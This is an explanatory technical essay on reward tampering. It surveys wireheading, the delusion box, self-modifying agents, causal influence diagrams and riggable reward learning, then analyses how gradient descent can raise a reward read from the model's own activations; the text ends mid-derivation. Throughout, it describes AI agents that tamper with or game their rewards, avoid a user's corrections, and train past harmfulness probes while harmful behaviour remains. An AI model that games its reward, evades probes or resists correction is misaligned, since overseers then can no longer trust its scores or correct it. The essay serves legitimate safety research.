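# Reward Tampering by the Optimizer: What Happens When the Reward Is Computed by the Weights Being Trained

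## Reward tampering by an agent and by the training process

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns from numerical scores on its own behaviour, called rewards. Reward tampering is interference with the process that computes the reward, which raises the reward without improving performance on the task. Most work on reward tampering, including the older literature on "wireheading", is about an agent that discovers where its reward comes from and chooses to interfere. Some newer training schemes take the reward from inside the neural network being trained. The training procedure can then change what the reward measures without any part of the system choosing to do so.

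### Rewards, weights and readouts

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives observations and collects rewards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines the agent's policy as a mapping from everything it has done and observed so far to a probability distribution over its next action. For a language model, an action is a piece of text, and an episode can be as short as one question and one answer. A reward function scores the answer. This is a computer program that people either write by hand or train to predict how a person would rate the behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a search through possible policies for one that collects more reward.

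A neural network's policy is determined by its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts them during training, usually by gradient descent. Gradient descent calculates, for all the weights at once, whether a slight increase in each would improve or worsen the training objective. It then moves each weight a small step in the better direction and repeats. The policy answers questions, and the optimizer then changes the network that will answer the next ones.

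While the network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called its activations. Patterns in these activations, called representations, can encode facts about the text, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. To find a representation, researchers collect labelled examples and fit a probe, a simple function that predicts the label from the activations. In the simplest case, the probe's score is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a direction in activation space and b is a constant. A readout is a function that turns a representation into a number used as a reward.

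The main reason to reward a model using its own representations is that it costs less. Checking a long answer for factual accuracy requires extracting each claim and looking it up. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) estimated that using a large commercial model with web search as the grader would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps of one training run. Reading scores from a network's activations cost about $3,800. The probes were also well calibrated, meaning that when a probe gives a probability of 70 per cent, it is right about 70 per cent of the time. Activations can also hold information that the model fails to express in text. When Prasad and colleagues drew 256 candidate corrections for each factual error, choosing the best with a probe did nearly 15 percentage points better than asking the same model to grade them in text. *Alignment via Training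 Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason. Training on outputs rewards answers that look right, so a capable model may learn only to make its answers look right. The paper suggests that this could be harder when the training objective is computed from the model's internals.

Suppose developers are training a language model to answer factual questions. They fit a probe that separates true statements from false ones, and reward each answer with the probe's "this is true" score. The probe can read the activations of the network in training, using its current weights (a live readout), or it can read those of a fixed earlier copy (a frozen readout), as Prasad and colleagues chose to do. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, allow for both, and also for a separate model that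 reads the text. A live readout does not require a second network in memory, and it might keep up with what the model learns.

### Four ways for the score to rise without more truth

Suppose the average score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 over a week of training. The answers may be no truer than before, although the developers hope they are.

One possibility is that the policy has found answers that the readout overrates. Perhaps the probe gives high scores to dates and proper names, and the model now fills its answers with them. Leike and colleagues call this reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a reward function that wrongly gives high reward to undesired behaviour. They reproduce an example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward model's scores rose while the real game score fell sharply. Nobody had tampered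 with the reward function in that experiment. It was wrong in places, and a more accurate one would in principle have fixed the problem.

The readout's inputs may also be corrupted. If the model can edit the reference documents that go into the readout along with its answer, it can plant a passage that supports a false claim, making the claim look true. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this RF-input (reward function input) tampering, in which the agent inappropriately influences the information that the reward function has about the world. Leike and colleagues classify inputs that an agent crafts to trick the reward model as gaming, and interference with the reward model's observations as tampering, but the same sentence could fit either category when a system outputs only text.

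An agent can also change the reward function itself. A model with access to the training machine could overwrite the file that holds the probe's direction w, or add false labels to the data the developers use to refit the probe. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering. The standard example is Super Mario World, where certain sequences of moves let a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory raise its own score this way. In 2018, Leike and colleagues considered the existing examples somewhat contrived. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues could cite experiments in which language models managed weak forms of reward tampering in scenarios that researchers had engineered for the purpose.

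With a live readout there is a further route, and it has no entry in either classification, because both define tampering as something that an agent does. After each batch of answers the optimizer changes the network's weights. Those weights produce the answers, but they also produce the activations that the readout scores. An update can therefore change the score of an answer in which not one word has changed. Write r_θ(x, y) for the score of answer y to question x when the network has weights θ. If an update takes the weights from θ to θ′, the readout drift on that answer is

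r_θ′(x, y) − r_θ(x, y).

For a linear probe with fixed w and b, this equals w·(h_θ′ − h_θ), so the score changes whenever an update moves the activations along w. The same answer, with the wrong year for a battle, might score 0.4 before an update and 0.7 after it.

Libon and colleagues observed a version of this. They trained models against probes for harmfulness, passing the training signal through the probe's score into the network. When they kept the probe's weights fixed, the network's activations moved to the "harmless" side of the probe's boundary, but much of the harmful behaviour remained. They call such a probe frozen, but its readout is live because it reads the activations of a network that is still changing.

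Representations can also move when the reward is not computed from them, though how far seems to vary widely. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a 0.6-billion-parameter language model with a version trained with reinforcement learning. The cosine between the old and new directions separating reasoning questions from factual-recall questions averaged about 0.45, where 1 would mean no change. A freshly fitted probe still separated the two groups perfectly. This is one small model and one pair of question types, and a classifier that used only the words of the questions did almost as well, so the direction may partly track vocabulary. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports hardly any movement under direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model's score for answering from a supplied text rose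 from 0.58 to 0.96, while the matching direction kept a cosine of about 0.97 or more with its starting position. Neither study used the measured direction as a reward, so neither shows what happens when training directly optimizes the score.

### What sets readout drift apart

Bengio and colleagues compare an agent that tampers with its reward to a grizzly bear that does tricks for fish as a cub but, once it is grown and understands its own strength, takes the fish out of the trainer's hand. On their account, an AI system would need to understand how its rewards come about, make a plan, and have the means to carry it out. Everitt and colleagues require less. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. They leave open whether acting on such a goal takes advanced causal reasoning, and remark that competence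 often precedes comprehension. Even on their account, the agent must at some point take the action that tampers with its reward, whether it found that action by trial and error or by reasoning.

Readout drift requires no plan, because the optimizer only computes derivatives and takes a step. If the developers let the gradient flow through the score, the derivative gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the same answer scores higher. The model doesn't have to try tampering to discover that it raises the score. If the developers block that gradient and treat each score as a plain number, the optimizer no longer pushes the score up directly, but the weights still change, and the readout changes with them. As Fel and colleagues write, "detachment does not freeze the reader". In both cases, the model's only action is to give its answers.

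The timing also differs. The weights, and therefore the readout, stay fixed while the model answers a question. The reward function changes between episodes, when the optimizer updates the weights and the policy is not running. A policy that monitored its surroundings for signs of a changed reward would find none.

### When a change counts as tampering

Everitt and colleagues define reward function tampering in terms of "intended-RF conditions", the conditions under which the designers hope the implemented reward function will match, or come to match, the one they intended. An agent tampers if its influence on the reward function makes some of these conditions fail, so changing the reward function is not always tampering. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and two floor tiles set how much reward each kind of object brings. Mathematically, these tiles are like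 any others. They count as a reward function because the designers interpret them that way, and stepping on them is tampering because the designers assumed the agent would stay off them. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that a standard Markov decision process, a model with states, actions and rewards, does not contain enough information to determine whether tampering has happened.

The same test can distinguish tampering from other readout drift, though this extends the definition, which names the agent as the source of the influence. If the developers assumed that the truth score would keep tracking truth as it did when they fitted the probe, an update that raises the wrong year's score to 0.7 breaks their assumption. If training instead teaches the model the right year and the right answer's score rises, that is also drift, but the developers would welcome it. Other developers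 expect the representation to change and plan for it, as Libon and colleagues did in the runs where they updated the probe after every change to the network. Scoring the same answers twice can measure drift, but deciding whether it is tampering also requires knowing what the developers assumed.

In *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, Dabney and Barto (2010) deliberately changed a reward function by gradient ascent. They split the agent into an actor, which selected actions, and a critic, which supplied the reward. The environment supplied a separate score, called fitness, for example one point for reaching the goal in a three-room maze. The critic stayed fixed for one lifetime of the agent. Dabney and Barto then worked backwards through the record of that lifetime to calculate how each reward value affected the actor's estimates of its options, how those estimates affected its choices,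 and how those choices affected its fitness. They used the result to adjust the reward function to raise fitness in the next lifetime.

The method worked well in all three of their small test worlds. In the world where an agent must open boxes and eat the food before it vanishes, the learned reward function achieved a total fitness of 13,833, against 13,374 for the best one found by exhaustive search and 11,847 for a simple handmade one. The separate measure also showed that some sensible-sounding reward functions performed badly. When Dabney and Barto used the maze's optimal value function (the expected future payoff from each position) as the reward, fitness was no better than with random rewards, apparently because the agent had found a loop of rewarding positions and stayed in it.

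A gradient altered the reward function between episodes, with no scheming by the agent. It would be odd to call that tampering, because the designers intended the change and fitness constrained it. If the method raised the agent's total reward instead of fitness, the easiest improvement would be to raise the reward for every position the agent already visits, which would increase the total without bringing the agent any closer to the goal. A model whose training signal flows through its own live truth score is in much the same position, since no outside count of true answers enters the update.

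The formal results on reward tampering are about agents that make decisions. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, graphs that trace what an agent's decisions can affect, to work out which designs leave an agent with no instrumental goal to tamper. There are three views on whether such results apply to an optimizer that changes the reward by changing the weights. The first is that they do, because gradient descent on a score favours whatever raises the score, as a maximizing agent would, and it matters little which of the two does the maximizing. The second is that the reward's drift is a side effect of training and should not be called tampering. Fel and colleagues lean this way in their choice of words. They call the evasion of a probe "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation", which suggests an intent to conceal, because they would rather not "lend intentions to backpropagation",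 the algorithm that computes the gradients. The third view is that the contrast between agent and optimizer is mistaken, because the optimizer made the policy, and the policy's answers help to determine the optimizer's next step.

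## What the theory of tampering incentives proves

The word "wireheading" goes back to a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner ran wires into rats' brains so that the rats could stimulate their own reward centres by pressing a bar. The rats pressed it and neglected to eat. In 2011, Ring and Orseau asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* which kinds of artificial agent would do something similar.

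### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau study idealized agents. Each agent starts with a prior probability for every computable environment, updates on what it does and observes, and takes the action with the highest expected total future utility. For a reinforcement-learning agent, utility is the reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. In their setup, a "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent's senses. The agent programs the box, which can replace any observation before the agent receives it.

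Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p per step, because if the box exists the agent can set every reward to 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r + (1 − p), which assumes the agent earns the maximum reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that can earn 0.5 without the box switches by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that can earn 0.9 switches by the time it is about 91 per cent sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can become sure enough through exploration.

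An agent built to reach a goal uses the box to show itself the observations that mark the goal as reached. An agent built to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. An agent built to gain knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent then collects the maximum reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so its best strategy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. They present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as theorems.

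The reinforcement-learning agent computes its utility from its observations, so whatever controls the observations controls the utility. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history h. It then averages utility over the hidden states z that the program might have passed through:

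u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

In Hibbard's first example, three hidden switches change in a regular pattern that fails 1 per cent of the time. The agent sees two of them and earns 1 whenever it correctly names the position of the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. Hibbard proves that it will not, because its guesses would become less reliable as the random failures accumulated. In a second example, the agent averages 0.875 if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it deludes itself. He has no proof for a broad class of agents. He also points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would have no further reason to look. In a short follow-up, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard concedes that the approach needs an accurate model, but adds that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for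 a hair dryer.

Hibbard's utility function resembles a readout. The designers cannot write it in terms of the model's internal variables, because the agent has not learned the model yet. They write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and an algorithm matches it to some structure in the learned model. The algorithm may find no match. Hibbard acknowledges that the match may also change if the agent keeps learning, but his proof about the delusion box takes the learned model as given.

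### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can edit its own code can also change its utility function. In the same 2012 paper, Hibbard proved that an agent will not do this if it discounts the future at a constant rate and changes itself only for a strict improvement. The proof also requires that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed that whether an agent modifies itself depends on how it evaluates its future. In their model, each action consists of an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function for the next step. They grade the agent by its original utility function, assuming that this function captures what the designers want. In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug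 also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on which of three value functions it maximizes.

| Agent | Judges future events by | Expects future actions to come from | What it does about self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function in force at the time | its current policy | seeks it |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | has no preference |
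| Realistic | its current utility function | the policy in force at the time | makes only harmless changes |

The hedonistic agent types the command, which replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Utility at each step is at most 1, so if each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). The constant function reaches that maximum whatever happens on the board. The agent still types the command if it correctly predicts how the change will affect its later moves. According to Everitt, Filan and colleagues, any agent built to maximize utility as measured by the utility function it has at each step has this incentive, and they give reinforcement learning as the example.

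The ignorant agent predicts its future actions as if its current policy would choose them all. It therefore assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident.

For the realistic agent, the proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent considers installing a new policy that would play worse, by the original utility function, after some move by its opponent. The realistic value function uses the original utility function to score the moves the new policy would actually make. Installing that policy therefore scores lower than keeping the present one, and an agent that starts out optimal will not choose it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy is left unmodified, so he needed the rule about strict improvement. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

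This agent has drawbacks. It resists designers who want to correct a mistaken utility function. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it gains by turning itself into an agent that does not learn. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent hacking the chess program so that the board shows a win, since the hack changes what the agent observes but not its utility function.

The self-modification theorems of Everitt, Filan and colleagues do not directly apply to an optimizer's weight updates, even when the weights being trained also compute the reward, because the framework excludes two kinds of change. The first is ordinary learning. An algorithm such as Q-learning changes how it acts as it gains experience, but the framework treats it as one fixed policy, a rule from whole histories to actions that already includes the learning. The second is any change that somebody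 else makes to the agent. An optimizer's weight updates look like ordinary learning if the optimizer counts as part of the agent, and like somebody else's changes if it does not.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

The 2016 model gives the agent a direct choice of its next utility function. In practice, an agent might influence its reward function indirectly, for example by avoiding the person who was about to correct it. In their 2021 paper defining reward function tampering, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find such indirect routes.

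A causal influence diagram is a graph without loops whose nodes stand for uncertain quantities. Squares mark the agent's decisions, diamonds mark the rewards it maximizes, and circles mark everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means X may influence Y. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. In the simplest case, one arrow runs from the action A₁ to the next state S₂, and another runs from S₂ to the reward R₂.

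An event can be an instrumental goal only if the agent can cause it and it raises the observed reward. Each condition requires a causal path, so influencing a quantity X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. This holds whatever the numbers in the problem and however capable the agent is.

The converse fails because an arrow shows only that one variable may influence another. A diagram may contain an arrow from the weather to the reward even though the reward function ignores the weather. A path may also carry an influence that lowers the reward. Showing that an agent gains by tampering requires a particular case with specified probabilities and rewards.

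Everitt and colleagues also use a rule for quantities that affect the rewards only through the agent's own later actions. The agent can benefit from such a quantity only by learning from it, so its only possible reason to influence the quantity is to make it more informative. A robot might clean its camera lens for this reason.

### The gridworld with rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues represent tampering by giving the reward function adjustable parameters. The agent observes the reward R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world at time t and Θ_t is the reward function's parameters at that time. The intended reward is R(S_t; Θ_*), where Θ_* represents what the designers want. The agent's actions or the user's corrections can change Θ_t from step to step.

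In their gridworld, the observed reward is

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and the agent flips it by stepping on its tile. The parameters start out reversed, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. When the agent visits another tile, which represents the user, the parameters take their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

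A standard agent, which maximizes the total reward it will observe, sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is 0. In the diagram, the incentive to tamper is the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, which exists alongside the path the designers intended, A₁ → S₂ → R₂. Claim 1 is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. The word "may" is needed because a diagram cannot prove that the goal is present. For example, an agent has nothing to gain from tampering if its reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

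The first remedy is current-RF optimization, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. At step k, the agent scores all the possible future states it considers with Θ_k, the reward function in place when it chooses. Its objective changes from the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) to the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). Flipping the diamond tile no longer raises the agent's objective, because Θ_k would still count each diamond as −1.

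The agent's objective now changes whenever the reward function does, so its behaviour can be inconsistent over time. It might push rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Agents can deal with this in two ways.

A TI-considering agent accounts for how a changed reward function will change its later actions. It still has a path to the reward through Θ₂, namely A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, where the original reward function scores R₃. The best use of this path is to make sure that the next action serves the present objective. Claim 2 is that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. In the gridworld, the agent avoids the parameter tiles and the user, and gathers rocks. It is the same as the realistic agent of 2016. Although it leaves the parameters alone, its avoidance of the correction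 is also tampering by the paper's definition, because the designers had assumed that it would not walk around the user.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions by its present reward function. In that plan, Θ₂ has no effect on A₂, so no path leads through Θ₂ to the reward. Claim 3 is that this agent has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function, so it has no instrumental motive to avoid a correction or to seek one. In the gridworld it neither steps on the parameter tiles nor avoids the user, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The layout appears to help, since the user stands close to the agent's starting point.

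The TI-ignoring agent evaluates its future much as the ignorant agent does. In 2016 that indifference looked like a defect because an indifferent agent may wreck itself, but in 2021 it is what allows the user to correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues leave designers to decide whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting people change it. The learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent results even if nobody chooses. They cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action by the best action that could follow it, may be naturally TI-ignoring, while some variants of SARSA, which uses the action the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering.

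### What the claims assume

Claim 2 rests on three assumptions, each of which rules out certain arrows in the diagram. Claim 3 needs only Assumptions 1 and 3.

Assumption 1 is that the reward function is private, meaning that it cannot directly affect the state of the world, so there is no arrow from Θ_t to any state. If other people or programs could inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A live readout makes privacy doubtful, because its score depends on the same weights that write the answers.

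Assumption 2 is that the reward function is uninformative. Once the agent knows the current state and its own action, the reward functions it has seen tell it nothing more about the next state:

P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t, Θ_1, …, Θ_t) = P(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t).

Without this assumption, a TI-considering agent might alter its reward function just to learn something useful from the user's reaction. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would never see the later reward functions, so Claim 3 does not need the assumption.

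Assumption 3 is that rewards are state-based. The reward that a function assigns to time t depends on the state S_t and not on which reward function is in force at that time. A reward function that gave points for having a particular successor would violate this assumption and give the agent a direct reason to install that successor.

Everitt and colleagues note that the assumptions are easy to miss without a careful causal model, and that many real settings will satisfy them only partly. They recommend judging case by case how far each assumption fails and what the consequences are.

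### Learning a reward function without steering it

A TI-ignoring agent does not resist corrections, but it does not plan for them either. It may take an irreversible step an hour before the user tells it the step was a mistake. One alternative is an agent that treats corrections as evidence about the intended reward function and plans for future evidence. However, this agent may steer the evidence towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

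*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the advice. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

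A stronger property is that the process is uninfluenceable. This means that the environment fixes the probability of each reward function, and the agent's experience only helps it find out which environment it is in. Formally, for every history h and reward function R,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where μ ranges over the possible environments. If the child's parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because asking the mother makes "banker" no likelier than asking the father. But the child can still influence it. In a world where the parents disagree, the answer depends on whom the child asks, so that world alone cannot fix the reward function.

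Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its reward function rewards a win by that side. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides, so the agent is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. The agent still benefits from pressing the switch, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

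Riggable processes can be even worse, because an agent may follow a policy that is certain to lower its reward according to every reward function under consideration, if doing so steers the learning toward a reward function that gives it a higher score. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds, in expectation, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

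Everitt and colleagues adopt the term "uninfluenceable", but they describe an uninfluenceable process as one whose expected output is the same regardless of the agent's actions. That is Armstrong and colleagues' definition of "unriggable", and the chess agent shows that an unriggable process can still be manipulated. This seems to be a slip in wording, because Armstrong and colleagues class the corresponding designs in a 2019 paper by Everitt and Hutter as uninfluenceable in the full sense.

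In the first of these designs, called direct learning, the agent maximizes the intended reward R(S_t; Θ_*) and uses data from the user to estimate Θ_*. It cannot tamper with Θ_*, which is a fact about what the user wants, but it could tamper with the data. Everitt and colleagues therefore adapt their three assumptions. The data must not directly affect the world, the intended reward function must not affect how the world changes, and the rewards must not depend on the data. Every path from the data to a reward then runs through the agent's actions. Claim 4 concludes that the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes straight to the user and then gathers diamonds. If the designers added an untrustworthy source of corrections, the agent would disregard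 it.

Nobody ever observes Θ_*, so the agent cannot learn from experience how the user's data relates to it. The designers have to specify this relation themselves. One proposal assumes that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but this assumption does not describe data that the agent has corrupted. A mistaken specification can also lead the agent to dismiss a good correction as uninformative.

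The other design is a counterfactual reward function. The agent maximizes the reward function that would have been in force if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy from the start. Its real actions cannot change what would have happened under that policy. Under Assumptions 1 to 3, Claim 5 shows that the only instrumental goal the agent may have for its actual reward function is to make that function more informative about the counterfactual one. In the gridworld, the harmless policy could be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that knows how the user makes corrections can work out that this policy would lead to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It can learn how the user makes corrections from experience, provided that corrections work the same way in the real and counterfactual cases. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the counterfactual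 case.

Claims 4 and 5 are weaker than Claim 3 because they allow the agent to seek information and do not restrict how it does so. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates the user. They suggest an agent that both learns about the intended reward function and is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch the agent off without resistance.

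### Rewards read from the agent's beliefs

All of these designs protect the reward function but not its inputs. Claim 6 is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs too. In a second gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function takes the same four as input. By visiting a special tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view. It earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

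A reward function that takes the entire history of actions and observations as input could withhold reward for this. Claim 7 is that such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, since the function can reward the agent for following that policy. Everitt and colleagues concede that this is of little practical use, because designers who could write down the policy would not need to train an agent to find it.

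Their other solution develops Hibbard's idea. An agent that plans ahead uses a predictive model, which summarizes past observations in a belief state B_t. The belief state could be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward function scores the belief state instead of the raw observations, so a fake diamond brings no reward if the agent knows it is fake.

This makes the reward depend on how the agent encodes its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world. One predictive model might represent 90 per cent confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). If the second model replaces the first, a fixed reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the environment has changed. This is very close to readout drift, and Everitt and colleagues say that either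 further training of the predictive model or tampering by the agent could cause it.

The paper's claims, however, are about the agent's motives. Under Claim 8, a TI-considering agent with belief-based rewards may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, so that its later actions keep serving the same objective. The agent could instead let the model change and adjust the reward function to match. Under Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the predictive model. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

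Belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's belief states correctly. Otherwise the agent can game the reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues argue that the relation between states of the world and belief states is stable because the agent does not tamper with its predictive model, so designers can in principle learn to interpret it. But the relation is stable only if nothing else changes the model, and an optimizer can alter the agent's representations after every batch even if the agent has no incentive to do so.

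### Limits the authors set

The claims concern online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns during deployment, in the same environment that produces its rewards. Everitt and colleagues expect many of the results to carry over in some form to offline training, where data collection and learning are separate phases, but they leave the details to later work. They also assume that time comes in discrete steps, that the agent has well-defined actions and observations, and that the intended task does not change. The results do not help with a reward function that was wrong from the start.

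The paper also covers only outer alignment, which concerns whether a system's training objective is the right one, and not inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained model actually pursues that objective. The agents in the paper's pseudo-code pursue their objectives by construction. A TI-ignoring agent, for example, computes the expected total reward of every possible policy under its current reward function and follows the best. Training shapes a language model's policy less directly, so the model might ignore an incentive that the diagram permits or act on one that the diagram excludes. As of 2021, turning the designs into practical algorithms and testing them where tampering is possible remained future work.

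Finally, the goals in the diagrams are ways of getting more reward that exist in the environment whether or not anything exploits them. Everitt and colleagues expect these goals to matter mainly for systems "capable enough to make use of them", and they leave open how such a system would have to work. One could therefore treat the optimizer as the decision-maker, but would still have to show that the diagrams' assumptions hold for it.

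## What gradient descent does to a reward computed by the trained weights

An optimizer's effect on the weights at each step follows from calculus, whether or not the optimizer counts as a decision-maker. When the same weights produce the answers and compute the reward, the gradient of the average reward has two parts. One makes highly scored answers more likely, and the other raises the scores of answers the model already gives. Developers can train with both parts or only one, and the choice may depend on a single line of code.

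### Deriving the two terms

Take a single question x, and shorten the live readout's score r_θ(x, y) to r_θ(y). Write π_θ(y) for the probability that the network gives that answer. The average score is

J(θ) = E[r_θ(y)] = Σ_y π_θ(y) · r_θ(y),

where y is drawn from π_θ and the sum runs over every possible answer. The weights appear twice, in the probabilities and in the scores, so the product rule gives two sums:

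∇J(θ) = Σ_y r_θ(y) · ∇π_θ(y) + Σ_y π_θ(y) · ∇r_θ(y).

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to all the weights. The second sum is an average over the model's own answers, so developers can estimate it from a sample. The first sum is not yet an average, because it does not weight the answers by their probabilities. But the derivative of log π_θ(y) is ∇π_θ(y)/π_θ(y), so π_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y) can take the place of ∇π_θ(y). This gives

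∇J(θ) = E[r_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇r_θ(y)].

The first expectation is the behaviour term and the second is the readout term. The formula is standard. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) states it for any problem in which the same parameters appear in both a probability distribution and the function being averaged. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) derives it for language models whose reward depends on their own weights.

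Suppose the model gives the wrong year for a battle, and the truth probe scores that answer 0.4 and the right year 0.6. The behaviour term shifts probability from the wrong year to the right one. The readout term doesn't change the answers, but it changes the activations so that both the right year and the wrong year score higher. For a linear probe, it moves the activations along the probe's direction w.

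Most accounts of reinforcement learning give only the behaviour term. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, derive it in the same way but set aside any parameters inside the function. The derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) differentiates the probabilities but not the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, states that the one-term formula holds when the reward has "no explicit dependence on θ". Schulman and colleagues draw such problems as graphs. With an ordinary reward, every path from the weights to the reward passes through the sampled answer. A live readout adds a direct path, which contributes the readout term.

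The behaviour term uses only the value of each score, so it works even if the score comes from a person or a video game. The readout term needs the score's derivative, which a probe on the network's own activations supplies. The behaviour term tends to be noisy because it depends on comparing the answers the model happened to sample. Mohamed and colleagues show that its variance can grow with the square of the number of parts that make up the score. The readout term needs no comparison, because each sampled answer gives the exact direction that would raise its own score. It may therefore be less noisy in a small batch, although the formula doesn't guarantee this.

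### Three training rules

Developers who want to reward a model with a truth probe have three main options.

| Rule | Weights that compute the score | What each update follows |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | current | behaviour term plus readout term |
| Behaviour term alone | current | behaviour term |
| Frozen readout | those of a fixed earlier copy | behaviour term, since the readout term is zero |

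Under the full gradient, training climbs J itself. A higher score for an unchanged answer counts for exactly as much as a better answer.

Under the behaviour term alone, the software computes each score with the current weights and then treats it as a constant. The standard algorithms do this: REINFORCE, the simplest; PPO, which limits how far each update can shift the policy; and GRPO, which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. A developer who plugs a live probe into one of them gets this rule by default. In most machine-learning libraries, this rule differs from the full gradient by one instruction, which stops derivatives from passing through the score.

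A frozen readout gives ordinary reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, which rules out drift but not reward gaming.

The readout still drifts under the behaviour term alone, and the formula gives the effect on the average score. Write b for the behaviour term, c for the readout term and η for a small step size. The update moves the weights by ηb. The average live score has the full gradient b + c, so it changes by approximately

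J(θ + ηb) − J(θ) ≈ η(b + c)·b = η‖b‖² + η(b·c).

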